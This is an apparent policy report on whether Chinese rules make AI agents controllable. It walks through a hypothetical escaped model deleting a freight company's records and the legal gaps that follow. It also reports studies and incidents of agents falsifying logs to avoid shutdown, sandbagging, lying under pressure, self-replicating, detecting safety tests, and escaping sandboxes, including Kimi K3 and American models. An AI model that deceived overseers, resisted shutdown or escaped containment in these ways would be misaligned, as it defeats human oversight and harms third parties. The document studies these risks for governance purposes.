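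The second appendix to Framework 3.0, released in September, is an "Agentic AI risk management framework." Like the rest of the Framework, it is advisory. It takes up nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the appendix on risk grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI.

Unlike the advisory documents above, the standard on agents is mandatory. The Standardization Administration's order for it is dated 27 June 2026 (国家标准委, 2026), and its Chinese title means "Basic security requirements for agent applications". It is listed first in a batch of 29 projects that also covers heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. TC260 handles the technical work, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, CNCERT/CC and China Mobile are drafting the text.

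The drafters have 18 months, the longest period for any project in the batch, which takes them to late December 2027.

Here is how the documents do on the three-part test:

| Document | Duty on an identifiable party? | Enforceable? | About control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw warnings | Advice to users and cloud companies | No | Partly: mostly about attackers |
| TC260's agent report | No: it advises those who write standards | No | Partly: it includes limits on autonomy |
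| Implementation Opinions | Mostly tasks for ministries | No | Partly: most clearly the user's final say |
| TC260's guide of July 2026 | Advice to those who deploy or use agents | No | Partly: mostly about security |
| Draft guides on browsers and interaction | Advice to browser, agent and tool providers | No | Partly: mostly about security |
| Framework 3.0, including Appendix 2 | Advice to developers, providers and users | No | Partly: it covers permissions as well as resistance |
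| Planned mandatory standard | Expected: providers of public agents | Yes, once in force | Expected, at least for runaway permissions |

### Is agent security a form of control?

On one view, China is now writing duties of control into its rules under the heading of agent security. The Straits Times reports that China has begun turning its principles on loss of control into more specific rules for agents. In *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's analysis, Zhao (2026) likewise sees a shift from broad principles to detailed, operational rules based on risk. The planned mandatory standard supports this view better than the Opinions do, because it is the only one of these texts that could lead to a ban on supplying an agent.

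The opposing view is that these are ordinary cybersecurity measures. Least privilege, access logs and checks on plug-ins were standard advice long before people worried about AI escaping control. They protect an agent from outsiders and users from careless settings, but they do not change the agent's goals. TC260's account of planning risks in Framework 3.0 fits this criticism, because it attributes misread intentions and departures from the task to design limits, a changing environment or outside interference. A separate section, on model defects, describes models that break rules to finish a task.

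The criticism is partly unfair, because a limit on permissions works whatever the agent's motive. An agent that cannot delete files will not delete them, whether it has misunderstood the user, obeyed an attacker or decided on its own to delete them. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts go further and think that American scenarios of agents escaping control depend on the agents having unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose computing quotas, credit limits and a shutdown mechanism.

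This argument holds only for limits outside the agent's reach. If a bank refuses any payment above 500 yuan, an agent on somebody's laptop can do little to get around that limit. But the shutdown scripts in Framework 3.0's examples were within the models' reach. Useful agents also need wide permissions, and an agent can do a lot of damage with permissions its user has properly granted.

Security measures work least well against an agent that conceals what it does. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that aisafetychina summarises, tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Because the tasks could not be completed honestly, these rates do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.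 When shutdown seemed possible, some agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The traceable record that the Opinions call for in key settings is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot alter it.

The user's final say has a similar weakness, because a user who relies on the agent's own summary may approve something different from what the agent is about to do. Recovery can also depend on the agent. In another paper in the same newsletter, researchers at Tianjin University present AIR, a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through containing it and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage they measured. This is close to the ability that point 2 of the Opinions calls for, but the agent does the repairs with its own tools, so AIR suits an agent that has made a mistake far better than one that is resisting correction.

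Agent security rules can therefore control agents that exceed their permissions, and they are currently the most likely route to a binding rule. They do much less about models that resist or deceive the people in charge of them. The mandatory standard could partly close that gap if it required logs and stop commands to run where the agent cannot access them, and required testers to interrupt agents partway through a task. China Mobile, which is named on the study of falsified logs, is listed first among the standard's drafters.

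## Which binding rules would apply if a Chinese model escaped its test environment?

The mandatory standard on agents is still being drafted, so a model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory today would fall mainly under older laws on network security, crime and compensation. Legislators wrote most of those laws for human hackers and faulty goods, and the laws apply unevenly to an escaped model.

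Suppose a laboratory in Suzhou has trained a model called Kestrel, which nobody outside the laboratory has used. During a test of long software tasks, Kestrel escapes its sealed test environment and enters the servers of a freight company in Wuhan. It deletes booking records, and the company's lorries stand idle for two days, at a cost of 3 million yuan. Nobody at the laboratory told Kestrel to access another company's computers. The engineers notice after eleven hours and shut it down.

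### Before the escape

No binding rule required the laboratory to test whether Kestrel would do this. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* divides the country's AI rules into six areas, and only one, ethics governance, covers a model that its developers keep to themselves. An ethics committee may have had to consider whether people could control Kestrel, but it did not have to see a test result or a working off switch. The laboratory also had no general duty to tell an authority that it was training or testing such a model.

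The Cybersecurity Law comes closer to covering this case, because it applies to far more organisations than the AI rules do. It defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so a laboratory with only an internal network should qualify. Operators must follow a graded protection scheme, keep network logs for at least six months and have an emergency plan for events such as intrusions. Regulators can fine an operator that neglects these duties, even if it has no customers.

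But the law is mostly about threats from outside. Operators have to protect their networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and keep data from leaking. An inspector would look for ways into the laboratory, not for the kind of route Kestrel took out of it. Some security equipment works in both directions, and an official could argue that a test environment with a hole in it is a badly protected network. Even so, the laboratory could have met every ordinary requirement about intruders without considering what Kestrel would do if it found an opening.

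The law's AI clause, added in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, doesn't fill this gap, because it gives tasks only to the state. As AI Safety in China notes, it belongs to a chapter on support and promotion. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng values the clause for putting into statute the principle of weighing development and security together, which lower-ranking rules already contained. A regulator could cite that principle when drafting a duty to test models, but could not fine the Suzhou laboratory for breaching the principle itself.

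### While the model is loose

When an incident endangers network security, the Cybersecurity Law requires the operator to start its emergency plan at once, take remedial measures and report to the authorities. The freight company clearly has such an incident. It is less certain whether the laboratory does, since its own network may be working perfectly. The safer reading is that the laboratory must act too, because software under its management is causing the damage.

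During an incident, officials can also require a network operator to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. For Kestrel, that could mean an order to shut it down. This power passes the three-part test because it places an enforceable duty on an identifiable company and would apply even if everything Kestrel wrote were lawful. But officials can use it only once they know about the escape, and the order is useful only if the laboratory can still stop the model.

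Whether they would know in time depends on the CAC's incident-reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025. An ordinary operator has four hours to report a "relatively major" or worse incident to the provincial CAC office, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. The rules cover harm caused by software defects as well as attacks, so an incident can count even if nobody attacked anyone. However, its grade depends largely on damage, with thresholds such as 5 million yuan in direct losses or a leak of a million people's personal information. The freight company lost 3 million yuan, so unless the incident met some other threshold, neither company would have to meet the four-hour deadline.

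Damage is a reasonable measure of how serious an ordinary cyberattack was, but a poor one for an escape, because the most important fact about an escape is that containment failed. If incidents were ranked by damage, an escape in which the model did nothing could rank below a routine software fault at a bank, although a regulator would learn much more from the escape about what might happen next time.

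TC260's guide to AI emergencies, published in September 2025, has a similar weakness. According to AI Safety in China, it covers three types of incident:

- content incidents, such as illegal information or an AI that shares hacking techniques;
- data incidents, such as leaks and poisoned training data;
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service.

Kestrel doesn't fit the last type well, because the examples are attacks on an AI system and here the AI system is the intruder. The guide sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the next. None of the three criteria covers how far people have lost the ability to stop the system.

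Much of the practical advice would still have helped in Suzhou. TC260's guide advises companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor a model's inputs, outputs and network traffic in real time, and use automatic alerts, which might have cut the eleven hours to a few minutes. After an incident, companies should notify regulators, contain the problem and audit what went wrong. But the guide is for service providers, does not mention loss of control and, as a practice guide, has no legal force. Concordia AI thinks the procedures could build capacity that is later useful for more extreme risks.

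The national emergency response plan ranks above the guide. The party leadership and the State Council revised it in early 2025, and it now includes AI safety among the matters that need emergency preparation. The plan organises the work of governments and departments, so it could determine which officials take charge if an escape became a public emergency, but it does not set out steps for a laboratory to take with its models.

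### Would anyone have committed a crime?

China's Criminal Law probably would not apply. It punishes people who break into certain state, defence and scientific computer systems, who take data from or seize control of other computers, or who delete data with serious consequences. The Wuhan incident looks like the last of these. But the offences require intent. Under the law's general rules, carelessness is a crime only where an article expressly makes it one, and the articles on computer intrusion do not.

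Kestrel cannot be a defendant either. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts place responsibility on the people and companies that develop, provide or use an AI system, not on the system.

Intent in Chinese criminal law includes knowing that an act will cause harm and letting the harm happen. If Kestrel had already left the test environment twice that month, and a manager ordered another run without changing anything, a prosecutor could try to argue that the manager had accepted the result. The prosecutor would still have to prove what the manager knew. A laboratory that never looked for such behaviour would therefore be harder to prosecute than one that found it and carried on.

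The Supreme People's Court has signalled restraint towards developers. On 7 September 2026 it published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) ("Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving AI"), which contains 24 points of guidance. Judges are to punish people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, and to be cautious in judging innovative conduct in AI research and application. Jiang Peishan reports in *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) ("Technology is no exemption card"), an article in the court system's newspaper, that the court's adjudication committee wanted a firmer message on crime, and the drafters added a separate point on it. The article's example is a driver who switches on assisted driving, uses a home-fitted accessory to evade the system's monitoring and causes an accident. This differs from Suzhou, where the model itself defeated the safety system.

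The answer could change if people died, because Chinese law punishes some deaths caused by negligence. If Kestrel had disabled a hospital's computers and patients had died, prosecutors would have a stronger basis for charges, but they would still need to link the deaths to a particular person's negligence.

The Cybersecurity Law forbids any person or organisation to intrude into another's network, and the police can fine offenders even if the intrusion is not a crime. The laboratory might escape this fine too, because the Law on Administrative Penalty excuses a party that proves it was not at fault, but in this procedure the laboratory would bear the burden of proof.

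### Who pays the freight company?

The freight company has its best chance in the civil courts. Zhao describes the September Opinions as a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but they carry considerable authority with the judges who would hear this case.

Under Point 3, a claimant must show that the defendant was at fault unless a statute expressly provides for no-fault or presumed-fault liability. The reason, according to the *People's Daily* report *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) ("Supreme People's Court issues Opinions on AI disputes"), is that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. The Civil Code imposes no-fault liability for highly dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant or handling explosives. The freight company's lawyers might argue that testing Kestrel is such an activity,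 but the code does not name AI, and the Opinions give a judge little encouragement to add it.

The freight company therefore has to prove carelessness. In judging fault, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to weigh:

- the setting in which the AI operates;
- its degree of autonomy;
- how transparent the technology and information about it are;
- the potential risks and how far they could spread;
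- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

Greater autonomy is therefore relevant to the developer's duty of care, but the text does not state that it raises that duty. The freight company would argue that a laboratory running a model unsupervised overnight should take more care than one whose staff approve each step. The laboratory could reply that nobody can predict every action of a highly autonomous system, so it was not at fault for this escape. The freight company has the better argument, because unpredictability is a reason for stronger containment, but no published judgment on an escaped model settles the matter.

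Sun Haoliang, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, discusses risk more directly in *规则转译* (2026) ("Translating the rules"). In Sun's reading, providers owe a higher duty of care in high-risk uses such as medicine or finance, but the fault rule still applies. By analogy, a court could expect more care from the Suzhou laboratory because Kestrel was capable of dangerous work. However, Sun's examples are services in use, and Kestrel was an unreleased model being tested.

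Fang Jianzhong, a law professor in Hangzhou, says in *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt", 2026) that the standard for judging fault in AI cases is still not practical enough. The Kestrel case supports this criticism, since a judge would have six sets of factors but no figure for how secure a test environment should be.

The guidance could gain some force in court. If a court has to decide whether the laboratory took reasonable measures, the freight company's lawyers can cite TC260's Framework and emergency guide and ask why the laboratory had no automatic alert. A judge need not accept either document as the standard of care, but a laboratory that had followed them would be easier to defend. Laboratories therefore have some reason to follow the guidance even for models that never go on sale, which the pressure from filing does not reach.

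Carelessness would also be hard to prove, because the records that would show it are in Suzhou. According to Sun, courts can collect and preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain itself, and if a company refuses without good reason to produce electronic data it holds, the judge may presume that the other side's claim is true. These powers help only if the records are complete. The laboratory may have logged little of what Kestrel did, and a model that hides its actions could leave misleading logs.

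The court's committee was stricter with companies than the fault rule suggests. Jiang quotes its view that companies "cannot take only the profits and no responsibility", and reports that judges may hold a provider liable without prior notice when it ignores an obvious infringement. That remark concerned people who misuse an online service, so it would not apply directly to Kestrel, but it suggests that judges would have little sympathy for a laboratory that had ignored earlier escapes.

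### Robots and the product question

The freight company would be better off if Kestrel counted as a product, because a producer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. Law.asia's *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit* sets out the argument that a chatbot is a product because Chinese product law is not limited to physical objects and a developer processes and distributes a chatbot much like other goods. The Generative AI Measures are an obstacle to this argument because they define generative AI as a service.

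The Hangzhou Internet Court took the service view in a case that began in June 2025. A user named Liang asked an AI about a university and received details of a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the AI stood by its answer and even promised compensation. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the court ruled that AI-generated content was a service, not a product. A lawyer could try to distinguish Kestrel's case because Kestrel deleted records rather than inventing a campus, but the September Opinions also point towards fault-based liability for software.

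Sun explains that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, instead fall under product liability because they act directly on people and property. To decide whether a product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Autonomy matters here too, but it bears on whether the product was defective, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless.

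Even the stricter rules for machines protect people less while a system is still in-house. Suppose Kestrel controlled a warehouse robot that the laboratory had sold, and the robot ignored a stop button and injured a worker. The worker could sue over the defective robot. If the robot were instead a prototype that had never left the laboratory, the laboratory would have a defence under the Product Quality Law, which does not hold producers liable for products they never put into circulation. The injured person would have to rely on fault-based liability or workplace injury rules.

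When several companies build a robot, courts must also divide the blame among them. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that Wang Jiangqiao, an official at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, has outlined "layered liability" for such cases. For cars with assisted driving, the September Opinions already let judges split responsibility between the driver and the companies that made and sold the car. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) ("A yardstick for AI disputes") that each party pays according to its share of the blame, or equally if nobody can separate the shares.

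### If Kestrel were public, or open

If the laboratory had filed Kestrel and offered it as a public assistant that can use tools, and Kestrel had entered the freight company's servers while doing a job for a customer, the CAC would have much more leverage. It would already have the provider's file, could demand explanations of the model and its training data, and could order a suspension. A provider that defied an order to meet its network security duties could face criminal charges if the consequences were serious. Filing would not ensure that anyone had checked Kestrel for such behaviour beforehand, because the filing tests assess a chatbot's answers.

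Compensation would now involve the customer too. If the customer asked only for cheaper freight rates, most of the fault would probably lie with the provider. If the customer deliberately steered Kestrel towards the freight company's servers, the customer could be liable and perhaps guilty of intrusion. The Opinions also have a notice procedure that requires a provider to act once a victim complains, but it is designed for harmful content, and the booking records would be gone before the freight company had written its complaint.

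In the remaining version, the laboratory publishes Kestrel's weights, and a firm in Chengdu runs a copy that enters the freight company's servers. The Chengdu firm is the network operator, so the duties to respond and report fall on it first. The laboratory cannot shut the copy down. The Supreme People's Court asks judges to consider how open and closed models differ in this respect, both in how far their risks spread and in how much control the developer keeps.

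The Opinions may go further and excuse the laboratory. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026) ("People first, AI for good"), another article in the court system's newspaper, the point on open-source software means that a developer may bear no liability if it offers code free of charge and has publicly explained the code's functions and safety risks. Shen justifies the exemption by arguing that developers who give their work away cannot control what others later build with it.

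It is doubtful whether the exemption covers Kestrel. It appears in the intellectual property part of the Opinions and refers to "code modules", so a judge would have to read it very broadly to cover model weights and wrecked booking records. Fang says the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are still hard to apply. If the exemption does apply, its requirement to explain safety risks gives laboratories a useful incentive to disclose them. A laboratory that had seen Kestrel leave a test environment and published the weights without mentioning it would not have met that requirement and should lose the protection.

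For the original case, the unreleased model, the rules line up as follows. The row on robots covers the variation with a machine.

| Stage | Rule | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Generative AI Measures | Assess and file a public service that can shape opinion | Kestrel is not offered to the public |
| Before | Ethics review measures | A committee considers whether people can control the system | No compulsory test, and some projects need no review |
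| Before | Cybersecurity Law, duties of network operators | Protect the network, keep logs, have an emergency plan | Aimed at intruders, not at a model getting out |
| Before | Cybersecurity Law, AI clause | The state strengthens monitoring and supervision | No duty on the laboratory |
| During | Cybersecurity Law and CAC reporting rules | Respond, report serious incidents, obey orders to remove the danger | Deadlines depend on damage, not on failed containment |
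| During | National emergency response plan | Governments and departments prepare and coordinate | No specific duty to contain a model |
| During | TC260's emergency guide | Monitor, contain, notify and review | Voluntary, and silent on loss of control |
| After | Criminal Law on computer intrusion | Do not intrude or destroy data deliberately | No offence if no person intended it |
| After | Civil Code and the September Opinions, for software | Pay for damage caused by fault | The victim must prove carelessness, with no set standard for containment |
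| After | Product liability, for robots | Pay for damage caused by a defect | A defence for products never put into circulation |

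## Do models that pass Chinese review resist loss of control when tested?

A company that launches a public chatbot faces a review, unlike the Suzhou laboratory, which has not released Kestrel. Reviewers grade only the chatbot's answers, but preparing for the review might also produce a model that stays within its limits. Published tests suggest that this preparation does not reliably do so. The tests are inconclusive, though, because American models fail in similar ways and no test compares a model before and after Chinese review.

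### Why content review might help

A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions has learned to follow a rule even when a user's request conflicts with it. The same training might help it follow a rule about which files it may delete. To prepare a filing, a company also needs people to test the model and a way to correct it, and both would help if the model misbehaved in other ways.

On the other hand, a chatbot can learn which subjects to avoid without learning how to behave when it has tools. If the training does not carry over to tool use, tests should find models that write acceptable text but act badly.

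### Acceptable text, unsafe tasks

The closest thing to a direct check is an AI safety benchmark that CAICT, the state institute under the industry ministry, launched in April 2024. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, compared three Chinese evaluations in 2025 and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

The state-backed benchmark originally covered content, resistance to attacks, and the safety of applications. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added agents and a category called frontier safety, which on paper includes self-awareness, deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

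The published results cover much less. In 2025 CAICT reported only on made-up answers and the security of coding models. Its first 2026 results covered agents that run on the user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of version 2.0.

The result for on-device agents would be expected if content training did not carry over to actions. But an agent that carries out a malicious order is still under somebody's control, so the result is evidence about misuse more than about loss of control. CAICT also does not name the systems it tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the agents that performed poorly used models the CAC had filed.

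### An index for loss of control

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in leading models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia summarised the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, and the risk index combines them. The riskiest models combine high capability with weak safeguards, so a model can be riskier than its predecessor without behaving any worse, because it can do more. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety.

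Concordia assesses loss-of-control risk partly with MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A tester first asks a neutral question to find out what the model treats as true, then pressures it to say something else. For example, the tester might ask whether a medicine has side effects, then tell the model to write as a salesperson who will lose the job if the customer doesn't buy. If the model first says the medicine has side effects and then denies it, it has been dishonest. Only four models scored above 80 points on MASK, and 30% of all models tested scored below 50.

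Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or actions. That is reasonable, but honesty is only loosely linked to control, because a model could truthfully report everything it did and still carry on after someone told it to stop.

The record risk index, meaning the highest that any model had reached, rose in all four areas over the year:

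| Area | Rise in the record risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

A single unusual model, Chinese or not, can push up a record. Concordia singled out the Grok family, from the American company xAI, for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. The GPT and Claude families, also American, stayed low-risk in all four areas. Among the Chinese families, the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, but only for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology.

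Concordia AI's first-quarter report, published in May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This counts against the idea that content review helps with control, because if learning to refuse dangerous requests also taught models to stay under control, both should have improved. One likely reason they didn't is that developers can collect dangerous requests and train a model to refuse them, much as companies do for a filing, but nobody has a comparable list of situations in which a model might mislead its developers. The report covers developers in several countries, so the finding is about refusal training in general, not just Chinese review.

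In a more alarming update in August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so part of the rise may come from changes in how it measures risk. Even if the whole rise is real, more capable models could account for much of it, and loss-of-control risk may have risen less than the other risks.

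### How easily a model becomes dishonest

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tests models more closely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, selected thirteen models, of which eight came from the Chinese developers Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. Not every model took every test. Five of the tests bear on control:

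| Test | What the researchers do | Connection with control |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | Compare a model's neutral answer with what it says under pressure | Developers depend on what a model reports about its work |
| Sandbagging | Measure the model's normal score, then prompt it to reach a set lower score | A model that can hide its abilities can mislead testers |
| Emergent misalignment | Train the model on some wrong answers, then test its honesty on other subjects | Ordinary mistakes in training could produce a deceptive model |
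| Misevolution | Let an agent build up memories and make its own tools | An agent's behaviour could change after testers have approved it |
| Self-replication | Check whether a model copies itself to other machines, including when it faces termination | Stopping one copy would leave the others running |

The first two tests date from the laboratory's 2025 edition. About 83% of models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Larger and more capable models were not necessarily more honest, and honesty varied widely between model families. In the sandbagging test, models that followed instructions better were also better at underperforming on request.

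In the Shanghai sandbagging test, the researchers told the models how badly to perform, so the test measures whether a model can hide its abilities, not whether it would choose to. A model that underperforms on its own initiative, as in TC260's examples, would be more worrying. The result still matters for regulation because a company could instruct its own model to stay below a capability threshold.

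The main new result of 2026 is that training a model on flawed data can make it more dishonest, even on subjects unrelated to the errors. Liu and colleagues found this in all four models they trained further on data containing errors in mathematics, code or medical advice. The models all had public weights, and three were Chinese and one was from Google. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones.

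The researchers then mixed smaller and smaller proportions of wrong medical answers into clean data. Dishonesty fell as the data got cleaner, but even when only 1% of the data was wrong, the increase over the original model was about 30% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

The filing standard, by comparison, allows up to 4% of a human-checked sample of training data to be unacceptable. The two percentages measure different things, since the experiment used a small set of data for further training and the standard covers all the training data. The larger problem is that reviewers look for the 31 listed risks, which do not include subtle errors in code. A company could therefore clean its data to the required level and still leave in the kind of mistake that made these models dishonest.

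Models can also become dishonest after launch. When the researchers trained models on conversations that biased users had liked, the models became more dishonest than those trained on the preferences of normal users. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real product is uncertain. But companies do train on customer feedback, and they are not always required to reassess the model afterwards.

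Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection when agents gathered their own memories and tools. These agents kept reusing unsafe tools and finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. However, the agents that the researchers observed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to become less safe by taking part.

These tests could enter Chinese standards through a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the report, chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. Concordia AI reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, include agent safety and safety guardrails but do not mention deception or self-replication.

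### Kimi K3 leaves the sandbox

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox developed by Britain's AI Security Institute during a cybersecurity test. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the model did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

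The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had assessed Kimi K3 itself two weeks earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Such a benchmark shows how dangerous a model could be if someone misused it, but it does not test whether the model stays within the environment its testers set up.

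Kimi K3's escape was the mildest grade of loss of control, since there is no report that the model resisted being stopped. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, attributes the escape partly to a flaw in the sandbox's setup and notes that it caused no direct harm. The escape was therefore arguably as much a failure of the test environment as of the model.

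But a sandbox exists to contain a model when it does something its testers did not expect, and a model that leaves whenever it finds a gap is safe only if the sandbox has no gaps. Testers also cut models off from outside information to see what they can solve alone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). Once a model has a way out, its score may no longer reflect its own ability.

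Yaron Singer, chief executive of Frontier Security, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". His concern is mainly misuse. In late October Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, but Moonshot has published the model's weights, so the curbs would not affect copies already downloaded.

The published weights also make it harder to draw conclusions about Chinese review. The CAC reviews a service, in which the company can add filters and limit the model's tools, although the 90% mark for answers applies before filtering. Foreign testers usually examine the model without those additions. Liu and colleagues list each model's developer and size, and whether its weights are public, but not whether the CAC has filed it. A model that fails a foreign test could therefore be a version that no Chinese official has reviewed.

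### When the model recognises the test

Neo Research, a small independent laboratory, found that Chinese models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes the laboratory as one of the few that systematically test Chinese models on benchmarks first developed for Western ones. It also says that Chinese enforcement has focused on deepfakes, fraud and disinformation rather than on whether safety tests can be trusted.

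If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its failures are more informative than its successes. The filing review has the same weakness as other tests here, because its question banks are barely disguised and a model could learn to answer more carefully when a question looks like a reviewer's.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Few customers will threaten a chatbot with termination or demand that it lie to save somebody's job. The 83% figure shows that such pressure often makes a chatbot lie, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot lies in ordinary use.

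### Similar failures under other rules

The China Media Project asks why China, "a country so fixated on AI regulation", trails the United States on a basic safety issue when the United States regulates AI so little. It wants people to judge Chinese rules by their observable results, and it criticises "well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI for amplifying China's promises. Concordia's own figures partly support the criticism, since GPT and Claude kept low risk indices while several Chinese model families did not.

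Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had also escaped from test environments. The Straits Times notes that those models, unlike Moonshot's Kimi K3, then hacked outside institutions. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, the OpenAI and Anthropic agents carried out their hacks from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. The American companies reported these incidents themselves, while an outside firm reported Moonshot's, so the number of known escapes depends partly on which companies look for and disclose them.

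Company practices are weak in both countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company higher than a C- for existential safety, which covers preparations for the most extreme risks, and gave most a D or lower.

Models fail both with and without a Chinese-style review, so the review probably does not cause the failures, and it does not reliably prevent them. It could still reduce them somewhat, but the published tests would not show this. To find out, researchers would need two versions of the same model, from before and after the company prepared its filing. They would give both versions tools and a long task, interrupt them partway through, and compare how often each one stopped. The CAC could arrange this more easily than anyone else because companies already give its reviewers test accounts, but it would also have to ask for the earlier version.

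## Why has the concern stayed mostly in guidance, and would an AI law change that?

China's leaders say that people must keep control of AI, yet most official documents on the subject are advisory. Likely reasons include a wish for fast growth, a preference for guidance that officials can revise, doubts about how soon the danger will arrive, the CAC's history as a content regulator, and rivalry with the United States. An AI law could give regulators a firmer basis for rules about control. In November 2026 the government said it would speed up such legislation, but it did not present a draft.

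### Growth first

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put Chinese developers at the global frontier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders seemed surprised by this success and gained confidence from it. They invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to bring AI into critical infrastructure faster. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) study found that Beijing increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth, although Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk also became more concrete.

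A government with these priorities has reason not to burden its developers, which helps explain why Chinese AI rules often soften between draft and final text, as the Generative AI Measures did. It does not explain why content has binding rules while control mostly has none, because content rules are also expensive to comply with, as the preparation for a filing shows. Testing whether a model stops on command might well cost less. Officials evidently accept costs to industry when a risk matters enough to them.

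### Guidance that officials can revise

TC260 published three editions of the Framework in two years, faster than any legislature could revise a statute. Some Chinese scholars therefore prefer to regulate AI piece by piece, including Zhang Linghan, who also led a group that drafted an AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarises two newspaper essays in which Zhang proposed first adding AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. "Small, fast, and targeted" regulations would come next, and a comprehensive law later.

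Other writers were more sceptical of a general law, arguing in two state media articles in April 2026 that the "conditions are not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, aisafetychina reports.

Standards offer a middle way between guidance and law, because officials can revise them quickly and make them conditions of launch. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a full meeting of TC260's AI safety working group in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. Legal 500 says that enforcement authorities have turned from making rules to supervising companies.

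But a binding rule can leave the details to a document that is easy to change, as the CAC already does with the filing standard. A one-sentence duty to be able to stop a model would not go out of date when new models appeared, and TC260 could update the test for it every year. The preference for adaptable guidance is therefore a good argument against a long, detailed statute, but a poor one against any duty at all.

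### A danger ranked medium-low

In November 2025 the state institute CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks by priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked them by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Risks that are serious, likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe.

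CAICT gave "medium-low priority" to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). It judged the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and considered the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

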